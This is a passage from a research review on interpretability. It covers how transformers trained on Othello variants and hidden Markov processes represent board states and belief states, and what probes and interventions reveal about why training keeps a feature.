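| Classic | Four discs in the centre | traps an enemy disc | all change colour |
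| NoMidFlip | Four discs in the centre | traps an enemy disc | change colour only at the two ends of the trapped line |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | is next to one of the player's own discs | leave the board |

The networks have the same eight-layer design as Othello-GPT. Some learned from 20 million random games of one kind, and others from 20 million of each of two kinds. No token marks which kind of game a list of moves comes from.

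Classic and NoMidFlip produce different boards only after a move traps three or more discs in a line, which can happen as early as the fifth move. Suppose Black plays F4, White F3, Black F2 and White G4. Each of these moves traps a single disc, so the boards are still identical. Black then plays H4, which traps the white discs on E4, F4 and G4 against the black disc on D4. All three turn black in Classic, but the middle one, F4, stays white in NoMidFlip.

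White's legal replies in Classic are D3, F5 and G2. NoMidFlip also allows C4, D6 and F1, each of which traps black discs against F4.

The best prediction after such an ambiguous list is a mixture. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of move *x* under the rules of one game, which is one divided by the number of legal moves if *x* is legal and zero if it isn't. Then

P(*x*) = P(Classic)·*q*_Classic(*x*) + P(NoMidFlip)·*q*_NoMidFlip(*x*),

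where P(Classic) and P(NoMidFlip) are the probabilities of the two games given the moves so far. In the example, both games offered the same choices at each of the first five turns, so each has a probability of one half. D3, F5 and G2 should therefore get ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅙ = ¼ each, while C4, D6 and F1 should get ½ × ⅙ = 1/12 each. If White plays C4, the game must be NoMidFlip. If White plays D3, which is twice as likely in Classic, the probability of Classic rises to two thirds.

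A network with this mixture would have an average loss of about 1.66 on White's reply. One with only the NoMidFlip board would give all six moves a probability of one sixth, for a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. One with only the Classic board would do far worse, because it would give almost no probability to C4, D6 and F1, and White plays one of them a quarter of the time. The loss therefore favours keeping information about both boards.

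Chawla and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score for giving every move equal probability. In the example, a predictor that always assumed NoMidFlip would score about 0.95. The network trained on both games averaged 0.991 on Classic games and 0.983 on NoMidFlip games, only about half a percentage point below networks trained on one game.

### What the two games share

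Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every game. In the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, the probes for the two games used nearly the same directions, with a similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Chawla and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in one game with the probe for the other, and this changed the predicted moves nearly as well as using the matching probe. The same was true of Classic and DelFlank, although their directions had a similarity of only about 0.67.

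The network therefore uses much the same feature for "this square is mine" in games where different rules determine whose disc is there. This is evidence that the feature isn't tied to one update rule, such as "every trapped disc flips". Classic and NoMidFlip may share features because they have the same test for legal moves, so examples from both games would strengthen the weights that turn a board into legal moves. That can't be the whole reason, since DelFlank shares features with them too and has a different test.

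The two probes' directions differed more for squares that the two games would disagree about more often after a random ambiguous list. The rate of disagreement explained 35% of the variation between squares (R²) at the fifth layer, 73% at the sixth and 95% at the last. The directions for "empty" were almost identical, as we'd expect, because in both games a square stays occupied once somebody has played there.

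Some of this correlation may come from the probes themselves. The more two probes' training labels differ, the more their directions may differ, whatever the network does. Better evidence comes from inside the network, where Chawla and colleagues found a short chain of parts that carries information about which game is being played: the neurons of the fourth layer, one attention head in the fifth, and the neurons of the fifth. The fourth layer's neurons pushed the encoded board towards the right game's version on squares where the games disagreed and did almost nothing elsewhere. The size of the push on a square had a correlation of 0.975 with how often the games disagree about that square.

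Editing this chain changed which rules the network applied. After ambiguous lists, Classic moves received 48% of the probability that the unedited network gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Pushing the chain towards Classic raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip cut the share to 1%. A similar edit to the next most important attention head in the fifth layer had no effect. Switching the chain off reduced the probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. Most predictions don't depend on knowing the game, so a test that averaged over all moves would hardly have shown the damage.

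### A board that is rarely worth encoding

Encoding two boards for the same moves would have helped the network trained on Classic and DelFlank much less. Some move lists are legal in both games until at least move 50, but random DelFlank play hardly ever produces them. Chawla and colleagues estimate that of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. A long list that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from Classic, so the network predicts best by ignoring DelFlank.

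On these lists, the Classic probe read about 99% of squares correctly at the fifth layer, and the DelFlank probe about 67%. The DelFlank probe did very well on ordinary DelFlank games, so the network can encode such boards, but it doesn't encode them well when the moves also fit Classic.

The DelFlank probe learned from ordinary DelFlank games and may transfer badly to unusual lists, but edits to the network suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Pushing the network towards DelFlank at the second layer raised the probe's accuracy at the fifth from 67.1% to 77.4%, and the network predicted more DelFlank moves. Pushing at the third layer raised the accuracy to 75.8%. Pushing at the fifth layer, which had worked for NoMidFlip, barely changed the predicted moves. The network apparently settles on Classic in its early layers and then never computes most of the DelFlank board.

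### What this says about selection

The results support the view that training keeps information about a board where that information lowers the loss. NoMidFlip boards often matter after an ambiguous list, and the network encodes them, with the largest differences on the squares where the games most often differ. DelFlank boards almost never matter after a long ambiguous list, and the network encodes them poorly in those cases.

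We would expect this from gradient descent, because squares where the games often differ give many examples in which the two boards lead to different predictions, while squares where they always match give none.

In the rare DelFlank games, the true board and the useful board differ. Suppose a DelFlank game stays legal in Classic for 20 moves. The discs are in the DelFlank position, but the network mostly encodes the Classic one. Training favoured the most probable board given the moves, which here is the wrong one. (A network could also encode how probable each board is.) The error doesn't show that training failed to select for tracking the world, just as a monkey's alarm call can have the function of signalling eagles even if it sometimes goes off at an aeroplane.

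But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the rules change between NoMidFlip and DelFlank along with the benefit of encoding a second board. DelFlank has a different starting board, a different test for legal moves and disappearing discs, any of which might make its boards harder to encode alongside Classic ones. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping DelFlank's rules and adding many more ambiguous DelFlank games to the training data. If the probe's accuracy on ambiguous lists then rose well above 67%, the benefit would be the cause. They could also remove the benefit by using a game in which some squares have a different state but the difference never affects which moves are legal.

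Another useful test would be to read NoMidFlip boards from a network trained only on Classic, and Classic boards from one trained only on NoMidFlip. Jin and Rinard's formula for retraining requires this comparison, and Chawla and colleagues already have the networks for it. They trained each network only once, so we don't know how much the results vary with the random seed. All of their mixtures were half one game and half the other, and their probes were linear, so they could have missed a DelFlank board that was encoded nonlinearly.

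### New names for the same squares

Chawla and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, with different tokens for the same board. Their game Iago has the same rules and the same 64 tokens as Classic, but scrambles which square each token stands for, so the token for D3 in Classic might mean G7 in Iago. A network trained on an even mixture of the two games predicted moves almost perfectly in both.

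The model's encodings of the Classic and Iago boards were almost the same after a rotation. Before it, the similarity between the two probes' directions was about 0.03, no more than for random directions. The best rotation at each layer, which turned one set of directions towards the other without stretching anything, raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation in a 512-dimensional space can also partly line up random sets of directions, but these reached only 0.68.

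They also fitted a single rotation to the network's whole activity, pooled over all layers. They gave the network a Classic game, rotated its activity at one layer, and compared its predictions with the legal moves in the corresponding Iago game. With the rotation, the predictions were nearly perfect at every layer but the last; without it, they were far worse than an even guess. At the last layer, the rotation worked only early in the game, probably because no layers remained to process the rotated activity.

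A summary of *MetaOthello* for general readers concludes that the network understands the game rather than the surface symbols. The rotation results are weaker evidence for this than they look, partly because a network can have two separate sets of features that match.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, had already found networks that seem to work this way. They translated Othello games into artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the squares, and trained a network on two languages at once. A nonlinear probe trained to read the board from games in one language got more than 96% of squares right in that language, but only 53% when they applied it, without any rotation, to games in the other.

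Edits gave the same result. When Hua and colleagues edited the network's internal board using a probe for the language in use, its predictions averaged 0.28 errors. When they used the other language's probe, the predictions averaged 2.75 errors, about the same as with no edit. The network had a working internal board for each language, and editing with one language's directions had almost no effect in the other.

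That changed when the languages shared a few tokens, called anchor tokens. The probe's accuracy in the other language rose to 82% with one anchor and 97% with two or four. In networks whose boards lined up, edits with the other language's probe left 0.20 errors, compared with 0.19 for the matching probe. Anchors probably help because examples in both languages adjust the same weights for those tokens. Two languages could also line up without sharing a token if each shared some with a third.

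These results fit the ones for Iago. Hua and colleagues' 53% and the unrotated similarity of 0.03 both show that a network can encode the same board along different directions for different names. Hua and colleagues did not look for a rotation, and it's quite possible that one would have lined up their boards too.

A shared board representation was not enough for everything learned in one language to carry over to the other. Hua and colleagues trained some networks on a narrow set of openings, then trained them further on ordinary games in only one language. The networks improved in that language but not in the other, even when anchors had aligned the two languages' board representations. The improvement carried over only when the original training had used a common set of output tokens for both languages.

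This isn't surprising if training selects for prediction, because a network with two separate boards can predict as well as a network with one. Training rewards having the right board available in each language. The network seems to use one set of features for both languages because they share tokens, not because the games are the same.

### Does renaming preserve too much?

A more general objection to arguing from renamed tokens is that a consistent renaming leaves every statistical pattern in the text intact. If D3 follows C5 in 2% of Classic games, then the new name for D3 follows the new name for C5 in 2% of Iago games. A network that had learned only a table of which moves tend to follow which others would have learned the same table for both games, with the rows and columns in a different order. Its features could also match after a rotation, even though it had no representation of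 the board.

We can make this precise for two networks trained separately. Let *D* be the training games and π a renaming, and write π*D* for the renamed games. Only two groups of weights belong to particular tokens: the list of numbers that the network looks up for each token it receives (the token's embedding) and the list it uses to score each token as a prediction. Let θ stand for all the weights, and π*θ* for the same weights with those lists reassigned to match the new names. Then

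L(π*θ*, π*D*) = L(*θ*, *D*),

because the reassigned network does exactly the same thing to the renamed games. A step of gradient descent therefore has the same effect on both networks, apart from the reassignment. At the start, all tokens' lists come from the same random distribution, so *θ* and π*θ* are equally likely. Training on renamed games must then produce the same range of networks, whatever those networks have learned. Jin and Rinard relied on the same symmetry when they argued that they could avoid retraining.

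*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves a result of this kind for small two-layer networks that learn a form of arithmetic. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves one for next-token prediction: a network whose starting weights treat all names alike will continue to do so throughout training, if the steps are infinitely small and the loss is averaged over all possible text. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that not every renaming preserves a task, since some tasks depend on fixed relations between particular tokens. In Othello, rotating the board 180 degrees swaps D3 with E6 but produces another ordinary game. Most renamings of the squares produce move lists that are illegal under the old names, which is why a network trained on both Classic and Iago can tell them apart.

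The symmetry doesn't guarantee that one network trained on both games will use the same method for each. Its random start could in principle lead it to different good methods for Classic and Iago, so the match of 0.98 is a real finding. It shows that the network found the same kind of solution for both games, though we'd expect many other kinds of solution to produce a match too.

Experiments on ordinary language support this. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. They inserted invented facts, such as what an imaginary company sells, and measured how much training on a fact in one copy helped the network answer questions about it in the other. A score of 100% would mean that it helped as much as training on the fact in the same copy. The score was −2.6%,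 effectively zero, and a network with 7 billion weights did no better, at −1.5%.

Yet the two copies' embeddings had a similar structure, and a linear transformation could largely line them up. Gaber and colleagues conclude that the network learned the same patterns twice, independently. So two sets of embeddings can match closely after a transformation even when the network shares no knowledge between them. The single rotation in *MetaOthello* doesn't rule out such separate learning, because it may just move activity from the part of the network's space used for Classic to the part used for Iago.

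The proportions of the mixture also matter. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained networks on two such copies of English and compared the embeddings of matching words without first transforming them. The average similarity was 0.02 when each copy supplied half of the text and 0.28 when one supplied 90%. The similarity between the weight changes produced by matching sentences also rose, from 0.07 to 0.53. *MetaOthello* used only even mixtures, and an uneven one might lead a network to share more between Classic and Iago.

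A network that tracks the Othello board and one that relies on simpler patterns would both pass the renaming test, so passing it can't tell us which kind we have. A defender of the original argument could correctly reply that the patterns in an Othello transcript exist only because a board produced them. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) shows that a language model can work out what tokens do from the pattern of symbols alone, even when their names change from one text to the next, so the patterns that survive renaming are rich. A network that learned all of them would have to track the board or something equivalent, but a network doesn't need to learn all of them to pass the test.

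The objection also applies to the similarity that *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* found between different models' features. Those models learned from the same games, so they shared every surface cue as well as the board.

Renaming tokens rules out explanations based on features that depend on a token's identity rather than its role in the game. Translations that change the form of the text can rule out more. In one of Hua and colleagues' languages, each square has a name of one to three tokens, and in another, each move consists of a row token and a column token. Cues such as the last token, or the number of tokens so far, no longer mean what they do in a language with one token per move. With four anchor tokens, a probe from the single-token language still read 97% of squares correctly in both of the others. It is hard to see how a cue tied to single tokens could explain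 that, although a cue about whole moves, such as which square a player took last, would survive these translations too.

A simple control would show how much of the match in *MetaOthello* depends on the board. Researchers could train probes for surface cues, such as the last move or whether a player has already used a given corner, and compare the probes' directions in Classic and Iago after a rotation. If the objection is right, these directions should match about as well as those for the board. The rotation of the network's whole activity already suggests they would, because the later layers could predict Iago moves from the rotated activity. The rotation must therefore have carried over everything those layers needed, including any surface cues they rely on.

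## What is learned when the text never settles the hidden state?

In an ordinary game of Othello, the moves determine the board. When Chawla and colleagues mixed two sets of rules, some lists of moves fitted two boards, but a later move often showed which was right. Other researchers have trained networks on text that never determines the underlying world state. That state can then differ from anything a network could compute from the text, so we can test which of the two a feature in the network tracks.

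### A hidden bit

Most of these experiments use hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random among a fixed set of hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and produces tokens as it goes. The text contains only the tokens, so a reader can at best form a belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far.

Suppose the hidden state is a single bit, equally likely to start as 0 or 1. Each token reports the bit and is correct with probability 0.8. Between reports, the bit flips with probability 0.1. If the first report is 1, the probability that the bit is 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.80. The bit may then flip, so before the next report the probability falls to

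0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the second report is also 1, the probability becomes

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

After these two reports, the bit is 0 about 8% of the time. Even an endless run of 1s would not raise the probability that the bit is 1 above about 96%, because the bit could have flipped just before the latest report, and that report could be wrong.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule. For each token *x*, let *T*ₓ be a table of the probabilities that the process produces *x* and moves from one given state to another. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief is

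η′ = η*T*ₓ / (η*T*ₓ**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The top of the fraction multiplies the belief by the table for the observed token, and the bottom rescales the result so that it sums to one. For a report of 1, the table for the hidden bit is:

| | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Bit is 1 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The 0.72, for example, is the probability that a bit of 1 produces a correct report (0.8) and then doesn't flip (0.9). Multiplying the starting belief (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.13, 0.37), and rescaling so that the two numbers sum to 1 gives (0.26, 0.74), the same 0.74 as before.

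### What the loss rewards

After two reports of 1, the next report will be 1 about 70% of the time. A network that predicts 1 with 70% probability has an average loss of about 0.610. If it instead treated the bit as certainly 1, it would predict 74% and its loss would be 0.614. A network given the true bit could get the loss down to 0.573. But two texts with the same reports produce the same activity in a network, even if the hidden bit differs between them, so no feature can match the bit every time.

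Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove the general result that average loss is lowest when a network's predictions average over the hidden possibilities, weighted by how probable the text makes each one. They also trained a small network on sequences that each came from a new five-state process. Each sequence began with a description of the process's probabilities, so the network did not have to learn them from the tokens. On average, the network's uncertainty differed from the exact answer by less than 0.0001 bits at the length it had trained on, and by 0.03 bits at two and a half times that length.

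The result concerns a network's predictions and leaves open what happens inside it. For that, researchers again need probes.

### A fractal in the activity

Shai and colleagues trained a network on a process with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point. For this process, the points that sequences of tokens can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

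The researchers recorded the network's final activity, a list of 64 numbers, for every possible input. They fitted a linear map from this activity to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. A map with this many adjustable numbers might fit a pattern by chance, so they also fitted it on only 20% of the inputs, and it still worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. Checkpoints from earlier in training gave blurrier versions of the fractal.

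In this process, however, the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the fractal could be a picture of only the network's predictions. To check, Shai and colleagues used a second process that produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a reader knows where the groups begin and has just seen the first bit of one. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the third bit will equal the second if the first was 0, and differ from it if the first was 1. So a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 lead to different beliefs with the same next-token probabilities. Many of the process's 36 belief states share next-token probabilities in this way.

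The network represented such beliefs separately. Shai and colleagues used another linear map to estimate each belief from the network's activity, then measured the distances between pairs of estimates. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31%. The 95% is partly a result of fitting the map to the true beliefs, but the fit would have been much worse if the activity had contained only next-token probabilities.

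The full set of beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. The last layer needs only the distinctions that affect the next token. The others may survive in earlier layers for the same reasons that an Othello model distinguishes boards with the same legal moves.

A low loss doesn't require beliefs in this linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a network with hand-chosen weights that predicts the groups of three perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The loss alone therefore doesn't explain the linear form, which gradient descent tends to find.

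### How attention builds a belief

The update rule works through the tokens one at a time, but a transformer processes them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer network copes with this. Its attention head starts from the belief that is right before any tokens arrive and adds a separate correction for each past token:

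belief ≈ P(state) + Σ [P(state | token) − P(state)].

Each correction is the change that one token would justify if the reader had seen only that token. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. In the three-state process, if the state moves to each of the other two with probability *x*, the weight on a token *n* steps back shrinks as (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ. The trained network's attention weights closely followed this formula.

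The hidden bit shows why this sum isn't enough. After two reports of 1, the latest report alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.80, and the earlier one alone would raise it to 0.74. Adding both corrections to 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. The right answer is 0.92. In the trained network, the attention head produces a fractal of the wrong shape, and the neurons after it stretch and compress it into the right one.

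The sum also explains why a single attention head can fail. If the hidden bit flipped with probability 0.9, a report of 1 would be evidence that the next bit is 0, and the correction from each report would change sign at every later step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce these alternating signs alone. In Piotrowski and colleagues' experiments on a similar three-state process, networks with one head predicted worse and represented an incomplete set of beliefs. In networks with two heads, one head added while the other subtracted, and the network represented the beliefs correctly.

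The network therefore computes approximately the same belief as the update rule, but by a different method. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why gradient descent produces this method.

### Does training produce the beliefs, and does the network use them?

Training may contribute little to a probe's success. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small networks on four-state processes until their predictions were nearly optimal. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden state well from these networks, but about equally well from untrained ones. In the medium-difficulty version, the average gap between the probe's belief and the correct one was 0.0246 for trained networks and 0.0247 for untrained ones. A probe that received only the last four tokens did better than either, with a gap of 0.0114.

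As in Othello, even an untrained network passes on some information about recent tokens. If the hidden state changes quickly, those tokens contain nearly all the useful information, so comparing trained networks with untrained ones matters most for processes with short memories. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025), untrained networks fitted the beliefs much worse than trained ones, including for the three-state fractal. Training seems to produce the detailed pattern there, though we can't assume the same for every process.

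*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network uses its beliefs, which Shai and colleagues (2024) had not done. The text came from two hidden processes that respond to each other's output, and the network kept a separate belief about each. The researchers replaced its belief about one process with the belief that a different text would have justified. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those the new belief implies. Such edits did not work well for some of the other processes they tried.

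Large general-purpose models can also form beliefs of this kind. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six such models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which belonged to families designed for the study. Linear probes at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs. For two of the four families, the probes recovered more than the next-token probabilities could account for.

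When Balcells and colleagues edited the model's activity to match another belief, its predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. An edit to an unrelated belief didn't have this effect. But a belief determines the next-token probabilities, so these edits changed both, and they may work only through the probabilities. The same doubt applies to Ehrlich and colleagues' edits. Balcells and colleagues also edited beliefs in directions that leave the next-token probabilities unchanged. Probes detected the change in later layers, but it is unresolved whether the change affects predictions further ahead.

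The new processes are unlikely to have appeared in these models' training data, so training can't have selected the models' features for tracking those particular hidden states. It must have favoured something more general, such as a way to infer from a text what kind of process produced it and what state that process is in.

### Beliefs about which hidden states?

Infinitely many hidden Markov processes can produce text with the same statistics, so the text alone doesn't determine which one produced it. Shai and colleagues expected a network to form beliefs about the states of the smallest such process. Riechers and colleagues tested a harder case, in which no process with finitely many hidden states could produce the text.

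The mathematics of quantum theory describes some of this text very compactly, using a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. Another of the texts needs a still more general theory. In both cases, the compact description is a short list of numbers that changes after each token by the same multiply-and-rescale rule, but the numbers are no longer probabilities of hidden states. The trained networks are ordinary programs, yet their activity matched these lists much better than it matched beliefs from the best ordinary approximation the researchers tried.

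A program could produce such text by storing only the current list and updating it after every token. The text would then determine everything the program stores, leaving nothing hidden, yet networks learn the same kind of feature. This suggests that they learn a summary of whatever in the past helps to predict the future. When there is a hidden state, that summary is a belief about it.

The loss doesn't fully determine the form of the summary. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream, so that each token stood for one combination of their outputs. Representing beliefs about the five processes takes 242 numbers jointly but only 10 separately. The network's activity came to vary mostly along about 10 directions.

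The researchers then linked the processes, so that keeping a separate belief about each one left out some useful information. Networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added the missing information later. Gradient descent is apparently biased toward separate beliefs and moves away from them only under sustained pressure from the loss.

### Hidden cards

Poker is a more natural example of a game with a hidden state, since players can't see each other's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) generated more than two million hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The simulated players had randomly chosen styles, such as how often they bluffed, and based their decisions partly on estimates of their chances of winning. The researchers trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on records of these hands. They replaced some tokens with a gap marker, moved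 the missing tokens to the end, and calculated the loss only on those. The model was therefore trained to fill gaps, often with later events in view, rather than simply to predict what comes next.

A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98%. These results are weak evidence about beliefs, because the rank follows from cards listed in the text. The nonlinear probe may have computed the rank itself from the cards, as Jin and Rinard worried their probes might do with programs.

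The second experiment comes closer. Kamel and colleagues hid every player's cards except the first player's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's equity, which is roughly the chance of winning the hand. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, accounting for about a third of the variation. The information was clearest in the early layers. But a player's chance of winning depends heavily on their own cards, so a probe could reach this score using only those, even if the model had no belief about anyone else's cards.

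A better test would probe for the probabilities of an opponent's possible hands. It could compare two games with the same visible cards, one where the opponent raises and one where the opponent calls. If the simulated players raise more often with strong cards, these probabilities should shift towards strong hands after the raise. Kamel and colleagues discuss editing the model's beliefs to see whether its predicted actions change, but report no results. The evidence for beliefs about a hidden state is therefore much weaker in poker than in the simpler processes.

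### Two ways to describe the feature

Next-token training rewards the belief that the text justifies, whether or not that belief matches the hidden fact. After two reports of 1, a well-trained network's activity corresponds to a 0.92 probability that the bit is 1, even in the 8% of cases where it is 0.

On one description, the feature tracks the hidden bit fallibly. The bit causes the reports seen so far and affects those still to come, which is why a belief about it improves predictions. The feature is reliable in that when it corresponds to a probability of 0.92, the bit is 1 in 92% of cases. In the other 8%, the feature is misleading, like a monkey's false alarm. Training may have strengthened the feature because it usually matches the bit.

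On the other description, the feature tracks the evidence. Given two reports of 1, 0.92 is exactly the right probability that the bit is 1, whatever the bit actually is. Gradient descent pushes the prediction towards whichever report comes next, and these pushes balance when the prediction matches what the text justifies. Text from Riechers and colleagues' stranger processes supports this description, because the same kind of learning produces a feature there even though it has no separate hidden fact to track. The two descriptions also differ on when the feature is in error, which matters for theories of what it represents.

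When the text and the bit disagree, the feature follows the text. A network receives only the text, so no training procedure could have produced a feature that followed the bit instead. The result therefore doesn't favor the evidence description. We would see it whether training strengthened the feature for its link to the reports or for the reports' link to the bit. A barometer likewise responds only to air pressure, but people keep barometers because pressure helps to predict storms.

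## Can a feature's present role show why training kept it?

People can tell us why they keep a barometer. Researchers have to work out why training kept a feature, usually from the finished network alone. Three claims about the feature are easy to confuse:

1. Information: the feature carries information about the world state.
2. Use: the finished network uses the feature to make its predictions.
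3. Selection: training strengthened the feature because it carried that information.

Probes test for information and interventions test for use. The selection claim is about the network's history, which neither method examines.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers in several fields mean by "representation". It distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for a task, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could identify the object. A rat searching a maze for food may have an easily readable record of the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find the food. A successful linear probe is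 evidence that information is in a usable format. Even if the information is useful, usable and used, however, the state carrying it could have formed for a reason other than its present use.

### When present use is good evidence

Suppose weakening a feature in a finished network raises the loss on ordinary training text. The last steps of training used the same loss and the same kind of text, so whenever a random fluctuation weakened the feature, gradient descent would have tended to strengthen it again. The rise in loss is therefore good evidence that training kept the feature because of what it does, but weaker evidence about why the feature first formed.

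A feature's present role best shows why training kept it when researchers test the network on the task it was trained for and editing the feature has a specific, predictable effect. The Othello edits meet both conditions, since they made the network predict moves that were legal on the altered board, and predicting legal moves reduced the loss throughout training.

### How the present can mislead

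Some features are by-products. In biology, a "spandrel" is a trait that looks important but arose as a side effect of something else. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives the human chin as a possible example. Similarly, Othello-GPT's activity differs between legal and illegal moves, although its training games contained no illegal ones. A by-product can even appear to pass a test of whether the model uses it if it shares a direction with something useful, because an edit then changes both.

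A component can also help early in training and do nothing later. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer networks on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. Early in training, the first layer's attention heads contributed directly to the answers. By the end, blocking this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Testing only the finished network would not have revealed that it had mattered earlier.

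Deleting components one at a time can also fail to reveal which ones the network currently uses. In the same network, deleting any second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect, and deleting the strongest lowered performance by about one percentage point. But several of the other heads performed well when each was the only one left. They had the same function, so the remaining heads could compensate when one was deleted.

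Other components stay but take on a new role. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) kept each image's label fixed throughout training. The network could either match the images, as before, or remember which label belonged to an image and look for that label in the sequence. It mostly matched images at first and later relied on memory. The second-layer heads copied a label in both cases, and the switch came from changes in the first layer. Giving earlier checkpoints the finished network's second layer hardly changed their behaviour, except very early in training.

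The copying heads became strong while the network was mostly matching images. Training later kept them because they worked with remembered labels, which is the only reason someone would infer from the finished network alone. The slow growth of the memory strategy also helped the matching strategy to form, so both roles probably contributed to the heads' early growth.

Finally, an edit can push a network outside its normal range. Suppose one layer adds 3 to some number and a later layer subtracts 3. The two steps cancel out, but deleting the first leaves the number 3 too low, which may ruin the predictions. Chen and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which a feature has become vestigial, like the human tailbone, but other parts of the network have adapted to cancel it. Damage after a deletion is therefore weak evidence of use. This objection applies much less to the Othello edits,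 because random disruption would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves for a particular altered board.

### When an easy property competes with a hard one

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which properties a network learns when several could help. They made images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, with ten options for each, and trained standard image networks to classify them.

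Much of the information was present before training. Linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. Another set of images each showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Probes on an untrained network identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

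When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network encoded colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and at some layers shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network favoured shape. In each case it favoured the property that was easier to read from an untrained network.

Hermann and Lampinen then made the easier property less reliable. Each input was a list of 32 bits. Half of the bits contained an easy property, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which depended on a nonlinear combination of bits. The hard property matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy property even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

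If the two properties' errors are independent, this is the wrong choice. When they disagree, the probability that the hard property is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

The easy property had crowded out a better one, whereas in the two-weight network the cue's early lead eventually disappeared. Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 training examples, which may have been too few for their network to learn the hard property well.

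Probes could still read the easy property fairly accurately when it was unrelated to the label, but they could read the hard property reliably only when the network was using it. A probe's success is therefore more informative for hard properties than for easy ones. Probes read the Othello board poorly from untrained networks, which makes it a hard property, so it is less likely than a simple cue to be present by accident.

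### Equal roles but unequal strength

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a network does not always represent a feature more strongly when training selects for it more strongly. They trained a small network to report two properties of a list of bits through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each property affected exactly one output.

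*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that the easy property explained more than 50% of the variation in the network's activity just before the outputs, while the hard one explained about 5%. Editing either property's direction changed the network's answer about that property and, unless the edit was extremely large, did not change its answer about the other. The network therefore used both properties, although the easy one explained about ten times as much of the variation.

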